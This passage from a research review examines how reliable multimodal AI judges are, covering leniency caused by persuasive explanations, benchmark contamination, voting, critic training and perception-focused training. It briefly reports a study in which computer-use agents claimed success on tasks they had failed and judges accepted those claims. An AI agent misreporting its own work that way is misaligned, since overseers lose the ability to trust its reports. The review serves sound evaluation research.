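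In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on 70 easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of the questions correctly themselves, but rejected only 84% of the wrong answers, and 77% when the answer came with a persuasive explanation. At least some of these errors must come from judges that could read the image well enough to answer.

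On a harder set of 180 questions, the judges could correctly answer only 52.1% themselves, so limited ability was a much larger part of the problem. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 29.7% when an ordinary explanation was added. Deliberate persuasion did not lower the rate any further.

Explanations also made judges accept more correct answers. The share of correct answers that they rejected fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, $d'$, from its threshold for accepting an answer, $c$:

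$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\big]$$

Here $R_{\text{wrong}}$ and $R_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With the average rates above, $d'$ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Explanations made the judges more lenient without making them clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

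This leniency is most harmful when judges score answers one at a time. If a judge compares two answers that both come with explanations, the effect could partly cancel out. The judges did use the images, since blank images reduced $d'$ in 40 of 44 comparisons across 11 judges.

Judges therefore misread some images, and on others they follow the text over what they can recognize in the image. VL-RewardBench detects both kinds of failure but doesn't distinguish between them.

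### How newer judges score

Newer models are better judges than GPT-4o, but they still make many mistakes. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 4,000 pairs covering image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80%, depending on the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored roughly 66% to 75%, and GPT-4o averaged about 60%. On visual reasoning, the task closest to VL-RewardBench, GPT-5 scored 70.2% and GPT-4o 51.9%.

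Human accuracy was above 90%, partly because Hu and colleagues dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly. They also filtered three of the four tasks by difficulty, removing pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine judges agreed. This removed easy pairs, but also pairs that nearly all the judges got wrong, which are the kind VL-RewardBench collects. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

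Judges favored richer answers here as well. On visual reasoning, they were 28 to 49 points more accurate when people preferred an answer with an image than when people preferred one with only text.

Small gaps between judges' scores on these tests mean little. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* estimates that telling apart the models it compared would take 13 times as many pairs on the first *Multimodal RewardBench* and 3.5 times as many on the reasoning part of the second.

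The newest judges that Cai and colleagues tested varied widely in how many wrong answers they rejected. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% without explanations and slightly more with them. GPT-5.4 rejected only 35.4% without explanations, and 27.1% with an ordinary explanation.

Similar errors occur when judges check the work of AI agents that use computers. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could tell from an agent's screenshots and reasoning if it had completed its task. On the 284 hardest records, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The judges' most typical mistake was to accept an agent's claim of success when it had failed, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

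## Training experiments on judges: what makes them more reliable

Li and colleagues tested whether judges become more reliable with repeated voting or with critic training, in which a model learns specifically to evaluate answers. They also proposed improving judges' visual perception and creating a cycle in which models and judges improve each other. Critic training has since brought large gains on VL-RewardBench, but much of the training data comes from the same datasets as the benchmark.

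### Repeated voting

Li and colleagues varied the number of votes behind each majority verdict from one to nine. GPT-4o's macro-average accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's accuracy barely changed. Between one vote and five, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL-72B and 2.6 points for Molmo-72B.

Simple probability explains how voting can do harm. If a judge has a probability $p$ of being right about a pair, and its votes are independent, the majority of five votes is right with probability

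$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

Voting raises an accuracy of 60% to 68%, but lowers an accuracy of 40% to 32%. Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B score below 50% on VL-RewardBench, partly because the benchmark includes pairs selected because they fool small models. Voting should help these two models on ordinary pairs, where judges are usually right.

Real votes are far from independent, though. If GPT-4o had a 60.3% chance of being right about every pair, seven independent votes would have raised its accuracy to about 72%. Because voting corrects only occasional errors, the much smaller gain suggests that on most pairs GPT-4o kept giving the same verdict, right or wrong.

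### Critic training

To study critic training, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic, which Xiong and colleagues made by training LLaVA-OneVision on about 113,000 evaluation examples. GPT-4o supplied the scores and rankings in those examples. Critic training is therefore a form of AI feedback, and the critic can learn GPT-4o's mistakes.

The pointwise version scored 52.9% on VL-RewardBench, 14.7 points above the untrained model. The pairwise version scored 47.4%, a gain of 9.2 points. These figures cover only the pairs for which Li and colleagues could extract pointwise scores.

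The gains are less impressive because the untrained model scored only 38.2%, which is 11.8 points below random guessing. Its score was low partly because another version of the same model had helped select the benchmark's pairs. With at most 1,250 pairs, the margin of error is at least about 3 points, so even the better critic is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The pointwise critic scored 9.1 points higher than the pairwise critic on hallucination, while the pairwise critic reached 60.0% on reasoning. A pointwise critic never sees the two answers side by side, which may make it less likely to favor the more detailed one, but the experiment doesn't test this.

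Later judges score much higher, using several designs:

- **Skywork-VL Reward** outputs a single number for each answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, trained it on about 190,000 comparisons.
- **R1-Reward** (2025) writes out its reasoning before it names the better answer, and learned to do so through reinforcement learning.
- **VL-MDR** scores answers on separate aspects, such as object counting or common-sense reasoning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, defined 21 aspects. The model picks the three most relevant to the question and combines its scores on them in a weighted average. With the same 200,000 training pairs, this design scored 70.8%, against 64.6% for a single overall score.
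- **Proxy-GRM** writes a rubric, meaning a list of criteria, and then applies it. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, trained it to write rubrics that another model can use.
- **M-Judger** learned partly from pairs that break the link between length and correctness. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, trained several versions from different starting models.

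| Judge | Overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench (%) | Training sources shared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024), for comparison | 65.8 | Not known |
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | VLFeedback, RLHF-V |
| VL-MDR | 73.1 | VLFeedback, WildVision, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | RLAIF-V |
| Proxy-GRM | 75.2 | RLAIF-V, RLHF-V |
| M-Judger (from Qwen3-VL-8B) | 80.8 | RLAIF-V, POVID, minus overlapping questions |
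| UnifiedReward, with further training by Chen, Yao and colleagues | 81.6 | RLAIF-V, POVID, minus overlapping questions |

Proxy-GRM's training shows where its gains came from. After each evaluation, a second model (the proxy) receives the image, the question, both answers and the rubric, and picks the better answer. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}$$

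where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the judge's own verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong, $r_{\text{proxy}}$ does the same for the proxy's verdict, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correct formatting and 0 otherwise. Supervised training on 10,000 examples took the judge to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning without the proxy raised this to 72.2%, and adding the proxy raised it to 75.2%. The proxy's success doesn't prove that the rubric is good, however. The proxy can compare the answers with the image itself, and the judge writes the rubric after reading both answers, so the criteria can hint at the winner.

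Qiu and colleagues also report 93.08% on hallucination, compared with GPT-4o's 67.6%, but the two scores cover different pairs. Their percentages imply that they counted 448 pairs as hallucination and about 480 as general, while Li and colleagues counted 749 and 183. Overall accuracy doesn't depend on the grouping.

Small gaps in overall accuracy are weak evidence that one judge is better than another. Before any critic training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.0% in the Skywork-VL paper and 31.9% in the VL-MDR paper. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of layers in the part of a reward model that outputs the score. Accuracy was 76.5% with two layers, 69.1% with four and 73.5% with five. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs can shift accuracy by several points.

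The best design also depends on the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues trained different designs on the same data, a model that outputs only a number averaged 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, ahead of R1-Reward's 71.4%. On Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward led 76.8% to 70.0%.

### Better judging or familiar data?

VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs come from VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. Every trained judge in the table learned from at least one of these datasets. The papers on Skywork-VL, VL-MDR and Proxy-GRM describe their data filtering but don't mention removing the benchmark's pairs.

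A judge trained on the test pairs can memorize the answers. Even without those pairs, it can learn how a dataset's creators made the wrong answers. POVID, for example, inserted errors into correct image descriptions, and a judge might learn to recognize the inserted wording without checking the image.

The reasoning pairs don't come from these datasets, which makes them a useful comparison. Skywork-VL's training raised accuracy from 42.0% to 80.0% on hallucination and from 43.4% to 66.0% on general requests, but lowered it from 63.0% to 61.0% on reasoning. VL-MDR improved on reasoning, from 54.6% to 69.1%, though it gained far more on hallucination. None of the first four trained judges in the table beat GPT-4o's 70.5% on reasoning. Shared data could explain this pattern, but so could the difficulty of teaching a small model to check mathematics.

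Chen, Yao and colleagues provide better evidence, because they removed training questions that overlapped with the benchmarks. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the remaining 142,000 ordinary preference pairs still raised its score on VL-RewardBench from 63.9% to 77.2%. If the removal was thorough, the gain can't come from memorizing test questions.

The improvement barely carried over to other tests, however. Accuracy on *Multimodal RewardBench*, excluding its safety questions, stayed at about 65%. On M-JudgeBench, a new set of 3,712 pairs built from exam-style questions, it rose only from 50.8% to 53.5%. After the same training, LLaVA-1.6-7B, a much older model, rose from 39.9% to 72.6% on VL-RewardBench but fell from 45.7% to 44.1% on M-JudgeBench.

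A high score on VL-RewardBench therefore doesn't show that a judge has become better in general. These judges may have learned to recognize hallucinations, which would be valuable, or they may have learned patterns specific to certain datasets. M-JudgeBench can't show which, because it mostly tests reasoning. New hallucination pairs from a source that none of the judges had trained on would be a better test.

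M-JudgeBench shows how strongly judges favor explanations. In its hardest part, one answer is correct but has no reasoning, and the other has a long, wrong explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 2.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.3%. The models that generated the answers had all failed these questions, so the judges probably couldn't solve many of them either.

To reduce length bias, Chen, Yao and colleagues used a search method that explores many reasoning paths for the same question, producing short and long solutions, both right and wrong. They paired these in every combination of length so that a judge couldn't succeed by always preferring the longer or shorter answer. Reinforcement learning on about 13,000 such pairs and a similar number of ordinary ones raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the length-bias tests from 26.2% to 44.5%. That is a large improvement, but the tests resemble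 the training data and the accuracy is still below chance.

### Better use of the image

Li and colleagues suggested, but did not test, two ways to improve judges' visual perception. One is visual search, in which a model looks for the relevant part of an image. The other is to use vision experts, which are specialized models for tasks such as detecting objects.

The results from trained judges complicate the advice to improve perception first. Skywork-VL and VL-MDR improved greatly on hallucination even though their developers froze the image encoder. Either the encoder already captured most of what the judges needed, or the judges learned to rely on clues in the text. Zhang and colleagues found that preference data without images can improve judgments about images, so at least some of the skill isn't visual.

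Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, changed the order in which a judge works. Models tend to pay less attention to an image as they write more text, so MJ1 describes the image at the start. It then works through four more steps:

1. It lists the claims in each answer.
2. It checks each claim against its description of the image.
3. It compares the answers on criteria such as accuracy and completeness.
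4. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed.

For the kitchen photograph, the judge would write down "two mugs" before it evaluated the claim about a bowl of fruit, so the claim would conflict with its notes. But if the judge had wrongly noted a bowl of fruit, the check would confirm the error.

Prompting Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with these steps, without any training, raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so the visual reasoning gain amounts to eight or nine pairs and could be chance.

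Kumar and colleagues then trained the model with rewards for correct verdicts, correct formatting and consistency. To test consistency, they swapped the two answers along with the notes the judge had written about them. The judge redid only its evaluation and scores, and earned the reward if it still preferred the same answer. Before they added this reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, but afterwards it chose each nearly equally often. The reward doesn't check the notes, so a judge can earn it with a consistent but false description of the image.

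The trained judge, MJ1, scored 77.0% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, up from 58.5% for the original model and just above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. Gemini remained ahead on visual reasoning and on mixed text and images. MJ1's score is impressive for a model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. But it doesn't show how much the early description helped, because Kumar and colleagues report no comparison with a judge trained on the same 70,000 examples without those steps.

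Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges err because they misperceive the image or because they don't use what they perceive. They changed a visual detail in a correct answer and checked whether the judge still preferred the original. When it didn't, they asked the judge directly about the image. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, the judge they started from, misjudged 23.5% of the pairs. These errors included 9.4% of all pairs where it also got the direct question wrong and 14.1% where it answered that question correctly.

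Their training uses three versions of each answer. In a kitchen example, the correct version might say that there are two mugs, so two people probably had coffee. The next version says that there are three mugs, so three people probably had coffee. Its reasoning is sound but its visual claim is false. The last version says that there are three mugs, so nobody has been in the kitchen, which gets both wrong. The judge must rank them in that order, and its reward is

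$$R = 1 - \frac{s}{3}$$

where $s$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order, from 0 to 3. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing.

After training, errors fell to 14.3%. Errors where the judge couldn't answer the direct question fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors where it could fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. Training therefore did more to help the judge use what it could already recognize than to improve its recognition. This supports changing Li's advice to say that a judge may need practice in applying its perception as much as it needs better perception.

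The test used the same kind of altered answers as the training, so the judge may partly have learned to notice the alterations. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a broader benchmark, ordinary preference pairs gave most of the benefit, raising the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores from 0.404 to 0.454. The correlation was 0.458 with pairs that had altered visual claims, and 0.476 when all three versions were ranked together.

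### Do better judges make better models?

The cycle Li and colleagues hope for depends on better judges producing better training data. Their evidence for it is the best-of-8 experiment, which used judges to choose among finished answers, not to train a model.

To test the training step, Chen, Huang and colleagues had several judges label preference pairs, then trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO on each set of labels. Two of the judges, MM-RLHF-Reward and VL-MDR, have macro-average accuracies of 51.0% and 71.8% on VL-RewardBench, but their labels produced almost equally good models. The score on MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination, rose from 3.2 to 4.1 with the weaker judge and 4.2 with the stronger one. On WildVision, a test based on real users' requests, the score rose from 54.9 to 67.1 and 68.3, respectively.

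One likely reason is that most training pairs are easier than those in VL-RewardBench, so the two judges often give the same label. The judges' scores are also much closer on other benchmarks, such as *Multimodal RewardBench*, where MM-RLHF-Reward scores 67.1% and VL-MDR 69.0%. A large gain on VL-RewardBench may therefore do little to improve the training data.

A judge that scores higher on a benchmark can be less useful for training another judge. Qiu and colleagues tried two versions of UnifiedReward as the proxy that checks Proxy-GRM's rubrics. The version that reasons before answering scores 73.8% on VL-RewardBench and the simpler version 66.1%, but Proxy-GRM reached 73.1% with the reasoning version and 75.0% with the simpler one. They suggest that rewarding a judge only for its final verdict can make its explanations less faithful to how it decides. The difference is small, but supervised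 proxies also beat reinforcement-trained ones when Qiu and colleagues trained both themselves.

Averaging the rewards from two or three proxies didn't help the judge. The best combination scored 62.7%, down from the 69.5% the judge had reached before reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to conflicting signals from the proxies, but a drop this large could also mean that the training itself went wrong.

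There is still good evidence that AI judges can improve other models. All the judges that Chen, Huang and colleagues tested produced labels that helped, and Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with BaseReward improved a model's perception, reasoning and conversation. But these experiments don't show whether the improved model would be a better judge, and it may repeat any errors it learned from its own judge. To find out, researchers would need to use it as the next judge and check against human labels whether it makes fewer mistakes.
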